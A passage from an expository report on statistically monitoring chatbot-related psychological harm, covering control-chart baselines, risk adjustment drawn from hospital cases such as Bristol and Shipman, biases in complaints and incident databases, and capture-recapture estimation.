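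The baseline also has to be long. If the weekly counts have only Poisson variation, the average of 25 of them typically differs from the true average by about 3.5 flags. That error is only about 1%, but a CUSUM adds it again every week. If the estimate is 3.5 flags too low, the CUSUM from the previous section gives a false alarm about every four and a half years instead of every 14. With an eight-week baseline, the typical error is about 6 flags, and an estimate 6 flags too low would cause a false alarm every two years. Reducing the typical error to one flag would take six years of data. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) reports that error in an estimated average substantially changes a CUSUM's run length even when the average comes from 1,000 observations.

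Few chatbots stay the same for 25 weeks, let alone six years. In its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI compared an updated model with one from August. A growing service also gains new kinds of users between releases, so it may never be stable for long enough to provide a baseline.

A short baseline can be unrepresentative, as happened with infection targets in English hospitals. In 2004 the government set out to halve bloodstream infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, and gave each hospital trust yearly targets based on its count in 2003–04 alone. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe the result at Taunton and Somerset. The trust had 37 cases the year before the baseline, 23 in the baseline year, and 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years. It missed its target in three years out of four, largely because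 its baseline count was low by chance.

They suggest averaging several periods or, where those don't exist, pulling each trust's baseline towards the average of similar trusts. A chatbot operator could likewise pull a new release's baseline towards the average of past releases. Suppose the invented service averaged 330 flags a week in the first eight weeks of a new release, and the true weekly averages of earlier releases had varied around 312 with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the eight-week average is 312/8, or 39, and the variance between releases is 100. The new data get a weight of 100/139, or 72%, and the estimated baseline is 312 + 0.72 × 18, or about 325.

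### Fixed, rolling and restarted baselines

With a fixed baseline, a slow rise builds up until the chart signals, but the baseline can become outdated. In 1991–95, about 7% of children died after open-heart operations at 11 English centres. *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery* reports that fewer than 2% of children in the United Kingdom now die within 30 days of heart surgery. The two figures cover different mixes of operations, but a unit's death rate could triple without an alarm if it still used the old baseline.

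Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, run a second CUSUM to detect improvement. When it signals, they recommend re-estimating the normal rate so that the chart can detect a later return to the old rate.

A rolling baseline, such as the average of the latest 25 weeks, avoids this problem, but it can hide a sudden rise in harm as well as the slow drift described in the previous section. With 5% variation between weeks, a three-sigma chart with a fixed baseline takes 21 weeks on average to signal a 10% rise. A 25-week rolling baseline climbs as the higher counts enter it, so the chart has only about a one in three chance of signalling the rise before the higher rate becomes the baseline.

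Restarting the baseline after each release makes sense if the new model changes what is normal, but if the new model itself harms people, the operator builds that harm into the new baseline. Suppose the invented service releases a model every eight weeks, and each one raises the flagged rate by 2%. Each increase is about six flags, no larger than the typical error in an eight-week average. After two years and 13 releases, the rate would be 29% higher, although no release had looked much worse than the one before.

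An operator could run two charts. The first restarts with each release and detects rises in harm within that release. The second has a fixed baseline, which the operator changes only after recording why it no longer applies. If only the second chart signals, the rate probably rose in small steps or when new releases came out. The second chart needs measurements that stay comparable for years, which is hard for a company that, like Anthropic, keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time.

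English regulators measured hospitals against more than one baseline. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues plotted stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, against the trust's own past, the average of all trusts, and a level just within the range they considered tolerable. The CUSUMs against the trust's own past and against the average both reached the lower "alert" threshold in July–September 2007 and the higher "alarm" threshold in January–March 2008. Because the two agreed, the choice of baseline was less likely to have produced the signal.

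### When the harm was there from the start

A chart that compares a process with its own past detects worsening. Any harm already present in the baseline period becomes part of the centre line.

*An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), a report for the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, traced death rates after open-heart operations on children under one. At other English centres, the rate fell from about 20% in the mid-1980s to about 12% in 1995. Bristol's stayed at 25% to 30% from the mid-1980s until 1995. A control chart that used Bristol's own early years as its baseline would have shown a stable process for a decade.

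The heart transplant programme at St George's Hospital in London stopped in 2000 amid concern about deaths. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues later applied seven statistical tests to all 371 operations (*Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, 2004). Twelve of the first 30 patients had died within 30 days. A CUSUM benchmarked against an outside death rate of 15% signalled at operation 57. A chart that compared recent patients with the hospital's own earlier ones detected only one change, a fall in the death rate.

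Suppose the invented service's chatbot had made 40 of the 140 people ill since its launch. The baseline of 312 flags would already include about 32 correct flags for those people, so the chart would not signal. If engineers then happened to remove the fault, the count would drop by 10%, and the chart might eventually signal an improvement, which would be the first sign of the harm. Something similar happened at Bristol, where the death rate dropped below the national average in 1995, when a new surgeon arrived. Spiegelhalter cautions that the kinds of operation may also have changed at that time.

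### When the users change

The flagged rate can also move because different people use the chatbot. Suppose 10% of the invented service's users discuss personal troubles with it, and the classifier flags 1.0% of them. It flags only 0.062% of everyone else. The overall flagged rate is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

0.10 × 1.0% + 0.90 × 0.062% = 0.156%

Now suppose the first group grows to 15% of users, perhaps because a newspaper recommends the chatbot to lonely people:

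0.15 × 1.0% + 0.85 × 0.062% = 0.203%

The weekly count rises from 312 to about 405, well above the 365 that triggers a signal on the p-chart. The new rate also exceeds 0.191%, the upper limit when the chart allows for 5% variation between weeks. The chart would signal in the first week or soon after, even though the flagged rate within each group had not changed.

Changes in the mix can also hide a problem. If the first group shrank to 7% while the flagged rate in both groups rose by a fifth, the overall rate would be 0.153%, slightly below normal. A service rapidly gaining users who want homework help could be in this position for months.

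Risk adjustment compares the observed count with the number expected given the mix of people in the sample. When the first group makes up 15% of the sample, the expected number is 30,000 × 1.0% plus 170,000 × 0.062%, or 405, which matches the observed count. When the group shrinks to 7%, the expected number falls to 255. The observed count would be 306, more than three standard deviations above the expected number.

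The operator also needs the unadjusted count, because a rise can matter even when a change in the mix of users explains it. If 100 of the 140 people with signs of psychosis or mania belonged to the first group, its growth to 15% would bring the total to about 188. The adjusted chart would correctly show no change within either group, but the sample would include about 48 more people who might need help.

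### Expected deaths at Bristol

In medicine, risk adjustment is often essential because some patients are far more likely to die than others. At Bristol, the statisticians had national data from a voluntary register, to which surgeons reported their operations and deaths, and from the administrative records of English hospitals, which were usable only from 1991.

Spiegelhalter sorted operations by type, the child's age and the period. For each combination, he left Bristol out and estimated the typical death rate at the 11 other centres, along with how much those centres differed from one another. He then calculated how many children would have died at Bristol if it had been typical:

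expected deaths = sum over all groups of (operations at Bristol × typical death rate)

For children under 90 days old in 1991–95, the hospital records gave 9.4 expected deaths at Bristol across 13 kinds of operation. Bristol recorded 24, an excess of 14.6 (95% interval 8 to 21). The interval allowed for ordinary differences between centres as well as chance, so a centre that was only somewhat worse than average would not have counted as unusual.

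Leaving Bristol out of the baseline kept its deaths from raising the death rate it was compared against. The control chart of Shipman's patients by Mohammed and colleagues, however, included those patients in the background death rate. One doctor among many has little effect on that rate, but a chatbot used by most people in a country would strongly affect any background rate that included its users.

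The adjustment was crude, because the data did not record how ill each child was. Babies under 90 days old made up only 7% of Bristol's patients, against 22% elsewhere, and they may have been sicker than usual. Spiegelhalter thought it unlikely that standard risk factors would explain such a large difference. Aylin, Alves and colleagues (2001), in *Comparison of UK paediatric cardiac surgical performance*, reached a similar conclusion about children under one in 1991–95. They estimated 19 excess deaths out of 43 from the surgeons' register and 24 out of 41 from hospital records.

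Mohammed and colleagues plotted Bristol inside the control limits in both 1984–87 and 1988–90, and outside them only in 1991–95, although they wrote that control charts could have provided a basis for action in 1987. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that a sequential test could have signalled after the publication of the 1991 surgeons' register. The later date is better supported, and it was still several years before the surgery improved.

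### Two alarm dates for one doctor

Richard Baker, who reviewed the deaths of Shipman's patients, had to construct the expected number of deaths from the records of other local family doctors (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). He compared it with the number of death certificates Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his practice. By 1998 the excess among people aged 65 and over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom the public inquiry later confirmed.

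The 2003 study of sequential tests also included Shipman, and gave an alarm date of 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors he was compared with. According to Woodall, one chart compared him with local doctors and counted only deaths at home or in the practice, while another compared him with doctors across England and Wales. Restricting the count to home deaths seems obvious only to someone who knows how Shipman killed. The 1985 date is also theoretical, according to Spiegelhalter and Best, because nobody had data on death rates by family doctor at the time.

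In the pilot study of 1,009 family doctors that the inquiry commissioned, annual death rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjusting for patients' ages. An investigation of the 11 other doctors whose charts signalled alongside Shipman's found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. A chatbot that therapists recommended to their patients could similarly set off an alarm because its users were already at higher risk.

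### Scoring each person by risk

The calculations for Bristol and Baker's review compared totals. A risk-adjusted CUSUM scores people one at a time, like the hospital CUSUM in the previous section, but each score also depends on how likely the bad outcome was for that person. Steiner and colleagues defined the score in terms of odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. If p is the person's expected risk and R is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect (2 for a doubling), the scores are:

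score if the event happens = ln[ R / (1 − p + R × p) ]

score if it does not = ln[ 1 / (1 − p + R × p) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each score is the log of the ratio of that outcome's probability under the raised odds to its probability under the normal odds.

With R set to 2, the death of a heart patient who had a 2.5% risk of dying adds 0.67 to the surgeon's score, and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient whose risk was about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. The score therefore rises much more when a low-risk patient dies and falls much more when a high-risk patient survives.

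Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 operations at a British heart surgery centre. They used the first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, to estimate how the risk of death depended on the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other facts known before surgery. The predicted risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%. An unadjusted CUSUM indicated that the trainee surgeons were doing remarkably well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been given the easy cases while the experienced surgeon had taken the hard ones.

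The CUSUM also detected change faster than a running total of observed minus expected deaths. With both charts set to give about one false alarm per 9,600 patients, the CUSUM took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for the running total.

In the invented service, with R again set to 2, a flag on a user who discusses personal troubles would add about as much to the sum as 69 unflagged users in the same group subtract. A flag on any other user would add about as much as 1,100 unflagged users in that user's group subtract. If more people who discuss personal troubles joined, the sum would not tend to climb, because the subtractions for unflagged users among them would tend to offset the extra flags.

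The risk model does not need to get the overall level of risk right. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, applied a Parsonnet score developed in New Jersey to 3,983 heart operations in London. The score predicted 376 deaths, but only 277 patients died. Poloniecki and colleagues still used it to judge which patients were at higher risk, but scaled its predictions to the hospital's own earlier results. The score's errors could change over time, though, and Woodall recommends monitoring whether the risk model still fits.

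### What could replace age and diagnosis?

A surgeon's chart adjusts for facts recorded before the operation, which the surgeon's skill cannot have changed. The equivalent for a chatbot would be facts about users from before the chatbot could affect them, such as their age and country at sign-up, or a psychiatric diagnosis they received before they opened the account. But people may lie about their age, and few chatbot companies know their users' diagnoses. Asking about diagnoses would create a sensitive record, and the people who refused to answer might differ from those who agreed.

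Companies have far more data on how people use the chatbot, such as how long they talk, when and about what. These data would probably predict flags better than age or country, but they are the most dangerous to adjust for.

In the earlier example, the share of users who discuss personal troubles rose from 10% to 15% because a newspaper had attracted lonely people. The same rise could occur if an update made the chatbot ask everyone about their feelings and encourage them to dwell on their worries, moving 5% of users into the troubled group. The flagged and expected counts would again both be 405, so the risk-adjusted chart would again show nothing, even though the chatbot had caused the rise.

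Adjusting for distress that the chatbot caused is like adjusting a surgeon's death rate for how much blood patients lost during the operation. Patients who bleed heavily are more likely to die, so the adjustment would improve the prediction, but it would also make a clumsy surgeon look average. The operator cannot determine from the chart's data alone whether the chatbot caused the distress or users already had it, and needs to know whether the distress began before they used the chatbot.

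One remedy is to assign each person to a risk group at sign-up, or in the first week of use, and leave them there. If the update then distressed people in the untroubled group, their flags would count as unexpected. Using the first week is a compromise, since a chatbot can affect someone within days, and it doesn't help with users who had already spent a year with earlier versions. The operator should also plot the size of the troubled group on a separate chart. That chart would signal after both the newspaper article and the harmful update, and investigators could then check whether the group's new members were new to the service.

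Whoever assigns the risk scores must also have no stake in the result. Steiner and colleagues note that surgeons who can add their own judgement to a patient's recorded risk may, knowingly or not, overstate it so much that their results always look better than predicted. A company could do the same by labelling more of its users "vulnerable" after every bad month.

### Could the general population serve as a baseline?

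A service's own past may be unstable or already harmful, so an outside comparison is appealing. The obvious candidate is the rate of psychosis or suicidal thinking in the general population. A much higher rate among chatbot users would seem to be a warning.

Survey rates are hard to compare with the chart's weekly rate because surveys often cover the past year or a whole lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. The average weekly rate would be about 0.1% if each of them did so in only one week, about 1% if each did so in ten weeks, and 5% if each did so every week. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is above the first of these rates and far below the other two.

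The definitions also differ. Thinking about suicide is more common than planning it, and many people who plan it would not tell a chatbot. If a fifth of those with suicidal thoughts in a given week wrote about them explicitly, the middle figure of 1% would become 0.2%. An analyst could place ChatGPT's users above or below the population rate by choosing different assumptions of this kind.

Psychosis raises a different problem because surveys and health records usually count diagnoses, which may not match how people write. A person whose schizophrenia responds well to medication may write nothing unusual for years, while someone who hasn't slept for four days may write like a person with mania and never be diagnosed. False flags also make the invented service's flagged rate more than twice its true rate, so its users would look worse than they are even against a survey whose definition matched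 perfectly.

An operator could at least adjust the baseline for its users' age, sex and country. As at Bristol, it would multiply the number of users in each group by that group's rate in the general population and add up the results. This would account for a mostly young user base, but not for people's reasons for using a chatbot. Distressed people may seek one out, while people in the worst crises may be unable to use one at all. And as more people talk to chatbots, a growing share of the people in any general population survey will be chatbot users, so widespread harm would raise the baseline too.

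Even a much simpler outcome than psychological harm can lack a reliable outside baseline. Death within 30 days of a heart transplant needs little interpretation, and few hospitals perform the operation, but Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues found the British average surprisingly hard to establish. Published and private estimates for overlapping periods in the late 1990s ranged from 9% to 12.3%, and their 2004 study used 15% as its benchmark. At the end of the series, three of the study's seven tests indicated too many deaths.

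General-population rates are therefore too uncertain to provide a centre line for a weekly chart. They can roughly indicate how many users are likely to need help whatever the chatbot does, which helps in deciding how many crisis counsellors to arrange. Other companies' chatbots would be a closer equivalent of Bristol's 11 other centres. Applying one classifier and one taxonomy to samples from every chatbot in the same week would remove the differences in definition and time window, and risk adjustment could account for some of the differences between users. The comparison would still miss any harm that all the chatbots caused equally.

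## Using complaints, incident reports and medical records when reporting is incomplete

Few people outside a chatbot company can read its users' conversations, so doctors, regulators and researchers rely on complaints, news stories, lawsuits and clinical notes. These sources sometimes include what transcripts lack, such as what happened to a user who stopped writing to the chatbot. They can also reveal kinds of harm missing from the operator's taxonomy. But a case enters them only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with a chatbot and reports it, and the probability that all three happen can change quickly.

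### Three factors in one count

The expected number of reports is a product:

expected reports = users × harm rate × chance that a harmed user's case leads to a report

Suppose the invented service has 20 million users, one in 100,000 of them suffers serious harm each month, and 10% of those harmed complain. The service then receives 20 complaints a month from 200 harmed people. If the complaints are independent, the control limits for the monthly count are about 7 and 33.

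| What changes | Users | Harmed per 100,000 | Chance of a complaint | Complaints per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 million | 1 | 10% | 20 |
| Harm triples | 20 million | 3 | 10% | 60 |
| Chance of a complaint triples | 20 million | 1 | 30% | 60 |
| Users grow by half, chance of a complaint doubles | 30 million | 1 | 20% | 60 |

A rise in complaints from 20 to 60 would set off the alarm whether the number of users, the rate of harm or the chance that a harmed user complains had tripled. The operator knows how many users it has, so it can remove the effect of growth by plotting complaints per million users. It still can't tell whether harm or the chance of a complaint has tripled. A fall in reporting can also hide a rise in harm. If harm doubled while the chance of a complaint fell from 10% to 5%, because users gave up on a complaints form that nobody answered, the count would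 stay at 20.

Like a classifier's sensitivity, the chance of a complaint can be low without spoiling the chart, as long as it stays steady.

### What drug safety learned

Doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects to drug regulators, but mostly they don't. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of side effects are reported. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, about 72% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report. Nobody should use a reporting rate from drug safety to scale up complaints about chatbots, because these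 rates differ 18-fold even between such similar illnesses.

The chance that a harm is reported also changes over time. Reports to the European Medicines Agency's database rose after legal changes took effect in 2012, and according to the German paper, the increase came mainly from non-serious reports by patients and other members of the public. New drugs can also attract more reports than familiar ones, a pattern called the Weber effect. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists this effect alongside media attention and changes in the law, and concludes that nobody can determine how much each contributes to the number of reports. A new chatbot model might likewise attract extra complaints in its first weeks just because it is new.

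Drug researchers often lack a count of users too, so they compare proportions of reports. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio:

reporting odds ratio = (reports of the event ÷ all other reports, for one drug) ÷ (reports of the event ÷ all other reports, for a comparison drug)

In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) calculated the reporting odds ratio for semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2018 to 2024. Semaglutide had 87 reports of panic attacks and 33,180 other reports. Dulaglutide, a similar drug, had 28 reports of panic attacks and 54,254 others. The odds that a report was of panic attacks were therefore 5.08 times as high for semaglutide as for dulaglutide.

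The number of users cancels out of this ratio, because doubling a drug's users tends to double its reports of every kind. A general rise in people's willingness to report also cancels out if it affects all side effects equally. Publicity about one side effect of one drug does not cancel out. European regulators began a safety review of semaglutide's drug class in July 2023. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 per 10,000 in 2023–2024.

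When Melamed and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug, the ratio fell from 5.08 to 2.82. When they also excluded reports received after June 2023, it fell to 1.38, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.75. That interval is consistent with no difference but also with more than a doubling, so the early reports alone could not rule out an effect of the drug. Randomised trials and studies of comparable patients showed no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety. The trials were not designed to detect rare events, but these findings and the timing of the reports make publicity the more likely explanation for the raised ratio. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* suggests that safety alerts may similarly have caused a temporary spike in European reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

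### Which lessons carry over to chatbots

Publicity can also increase complaints about chatbots, so an investigator whose complaints chart signals should check for related news stories and whether the rise began before or after them. The investigator can also compare two products. If complaints about delusions rise for one chatbot but not for a similar one with equal publicity, a general change in people's willingness to complain probably doesn't explain the rise.

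The proportion of complaints that concern a particular harm is less reliable for chatbots than for drugs, because the other complaints about a chatbot may concern anything. Suppose a service receives 2,000 complaints a month, of which 20, or 1%, concern psychological harm. A billing error that brought in another 2,000 complaints would halve that proportion even if psychological harm had not decreased. A better comparison group would be complaints about other health matters, such as wrong advice on medicines, though these may be too few to give a steady proportion.

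Three other parts of the drug method have no good equivalent for chatbots. The German study of children could compare reports with reimbursed prescriptions, which covered about 90% of the population. Nobody outside the companies has such a record for chatbots, and one person may use several of them, some without an account. The closest equivalent to dose is hours of use, but an hour spent on recipes is a different exposure from an hour of escalating delusion. A chatbot also changes with each update, unlike a pill.

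The outcome also lacks a standard diagnosis. Melamed and colleagues could search for "panic attack" because it is a standard term in an international medical dictionary. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, calls "AI-associated psychosis" a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis. A doctor may record such a patient as having schizophrenia, mania or a reaction to drugs, without mentioning a chatbot.

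### Searching psychiatric notes

Medical records avoid some of these problems because the number of patients treated is known. Olsen and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 2026, using notes from the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region. According to PsyPost, the services provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care for a region of about 1.4 million people. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings in more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

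Aarhus University's *New research* describes 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Chatbots may have helped some other patients, such as by letting them understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers stress that the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

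The 38 cases are about 0.07% of the patients. The match with OpenAI's 0.07% is another coincidence, since the Danish figure covers almost three years, includes only psychiatric patients and depends on what staff wrote down.

The number of notes describing possible harm rose clearly during the study, at least partly because more patients were using chatbots and staff were more aware of them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, attributes part of the rise to this awareness and believes that far more cases went undetected. If the share of patients using chatbots tripled and the chance that staff recorded a harmful case also tripled, the count would rise ninefold even if the risk to each chatbot user stayed the same. The number of patients harmed would only triple, and the rest of the increase would come from better recording.

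The starting date and search words also affect the trend. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so a count that begins that September was almost certain to rise. If patients later switched to other products and staff recorded those by name, a search for "ChatGPT" would miss those records and the count might fall.

An American study used a similar method and found a much lower rate. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* covers notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the notes of mental health patients for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. They separated chatbot use that worsened psychosis from harmless use, such as looking up recipes, and from delusions about AI in patients with no recorded chatbot use. The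 main result was 28 of 215,712 patients, or 0.013%, according to Lee's (2026) Korean article *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?").

The Danish rate is more than five times as high, but the Danish cases included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, while the Vanderbilt cases had to involve psychosis. The difference therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous in Denmark. As Lee points out, chatbot use also goes unrecorded if nobody asks about it, so the 0.013% rate may be too low.

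Unequal questioning could also distort comparisons between patients. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the Vanderbilt cases were in their first episode of psychosis. Such patients may be especially vulnerable, but doctors may also question new patients more thoroughly about recent habits than patients they have treated for years.

Even with perfect recording, a chart of one region's cases would detect drift slowly. The Danish study found an average of about 1.1 cases a month. If that rate had been stable, the chart would signal at five cases in a month and would take more than a year, on average, to detect a doubling.

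### What incident collections count

Cases in public databases have passed through more filters than cases in medical notes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, keep a record of it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definitions. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would enter the database. If press interest then got every case through one of those filters, the count would double.

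The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit news articles and other documents for human editors to review. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to classify clusters of news articles, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (potential dangers). Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries.

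The labels can also be confusing. One entry in the monitor is titled *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Therapy Cause Harm to Patients in California*, but according to its AI-written explanation, the article reports no actual harm and the entry counts as a hazard.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A control chart of either series would have signalled a large increase, mostly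 because of how the entries were compiled.

Using a different method, they also estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while badly handled ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%. But they assumed that 0.15% of weekly users had such conversations throughout both years on every major chatbot, and they took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests. The estimated improvement is therefore OpenAI's test result applied to the whole industry, and the incident reports contributed almost nothing to it.

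Case collections built for research may not be meant for counting. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) gathered 18 documented cases in which they judged that a chatbot had contributed to severe harm, choosing three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Anyone who treated these cases as a representative sample would conclude that chatbots contribute to homicide as often as to depression. The researchers used the cases to write 2,160 test scenarios, which is sensible because a test needs realistic examples, not their true frequencies. The collection could also include only cases that were severe and publicly documented.

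News coverage is similarly selective. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the articles in which the severity was clear, 57% concerned a death by suicide. Only one of the 61 articles with information on evidence cited police or medical documents, while more than half relied on chat logs or screenshots. The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, so a monthly chart of them would show nothing for almost three years and then a sharp rise.

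Slow harms rarely produce an event that a journalist can report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably under-count growing dependency and subtle persuasion for this reason. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Coverage can also shrink as a harm, such as chatbots endorsing delusions, becomes familiar and less newsworthy, so the count could fall while the harm continued.

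Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a media-based count of AI incidents can be checked, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month. The correlation was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for delays of up to six months. When they sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15% of the time, against 10% expected by chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the database, since the state's count includes minor collisions that newspapers would ignore. But media counts of psychological harm are unlikely to do better, because a delusion may develop in private, where it is less visible than a crash on a public road.

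An analyst could try to correct for publicity. In a separate analysis of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues adjusted the number of incidents for how often people searched for the word "deepfake". But a real rise in harm also causes publicity, so the correction can remove part of the change the analyst wants to find.

Lawsuits usually contain more detail than news stories, but their timing depends on lawyers and courts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a court had combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. A chart of filings would jump when those cases arrived, whenever the harm occurred. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues more generally that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm.

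### Asking everyone the same question

A fixed panel of clinics could keep the chance of recording a case steadier by asking every new patient the same questions, whether or not the doctor suspects a problem. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which chatbots a patient uses, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on work and relationships.

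Suppose the panel sees 2,000 new patients a month, and 2% describe a chatbot encouraging a belief or plan that their doctor considers part of their illness. That is 40 patients, with control limits at about 21 and 59. A rise to 3% would trigger a signal in about two months. The panel should also chart the share of patients whom staff asked, because a busy clinic that skipped the questions would otherwise seem to have fewer cases.

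The panel would make it possible to chart harm among people who reach a clinic, but it could not count those who never seek help. It also would not completely remove the effect of publicity, since patients who have read about "AI psychosis" may describe their own experience differently. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. The privacy risk is fairly low if each clinic sends out only monthly totals, although the answers would remain in patients' records.

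Surveys of psychologists are a weaker substitute. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reported that 35% of more than 1,200 psychologists had patients who used AI as an extra therapist. A psychologist with one such patient counts the same as one with thirty, so this percentage could stay level even if use among patients grew a lot.

Repeated surveys of the general population would reach people outside clinics. They are best at measuring how many people use chatbots and for what, a user count that outsiders lack. With 10,000 respondents, 25% of whom used a chatbot for mental health support, the control limits would be about 23.7% and 26.3%. The question wording and age range have to stay the same from one survey to the next. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites a survey in which 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI for mental health advice.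 Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) cites another in which 25% of 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots for mental health support. Plotted as successive points, the two figures would show a near doubling that might come entirely from the different questions and samples.

Surveys are much worse at measuring rare harm than common harm, because a few respondents who tick the wrong box could outnumber the true cases. A clinician's occasional labelling mistakes can cause the same problem. Surveys can be anonymous, so the privacy risk is small, but people in a severe crisis are unlikely to fill one in.

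### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. If the lists are independent, the share of one list that also appears on the other shows how complete the other list is:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

The invented service has 2,400 seriously harmed users a year, of whom 240 complain. Suppose clinics independently identify 300 of the 2,400. About 30 people should then be on both lists, and the estimate is 240 × 300 ÷ 30, or 2,400. The method can separate the two changes that looked identical at the start of this section:

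| | Complaints | Clinic cases | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual year | 240 | 300 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Chance of a complaint triples | 720 | 300 | 90 | 2,400 |
| Harm triples | 720 | 900 | 90 | 7,200 |

With 30 people on both lists, chance alone would typically put the estimate off by about 16%. That is precise enough to detect a tripling but not a small change.

The lists must also be independent, which is much harder to arrange. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, offers no such estimate because its sources already included the compilations that could have served as a second list. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor have a similar problem because both rely heavily on the same news. If doctors' advice led some of the invented service's patients to complain, so that 60 people were on both lists instead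 of 30, the estimate would fall to about 1,200 even though the number of people harmed was the same. If people who complained tended to avoid doctors, the estimate would be too high.

Analysts could use this method to chart an estimate of total harm, probably once a year. The privacy risk is substantial because someone has to match named complainants with psychiatric patients. Replacing the names with codes before matching would reduce the risk, but the company still should not learn which of its users are in treatment.

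### Linking conversations to health records

Linked data would combine what a person wrote to a chatbot with their medical records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records.

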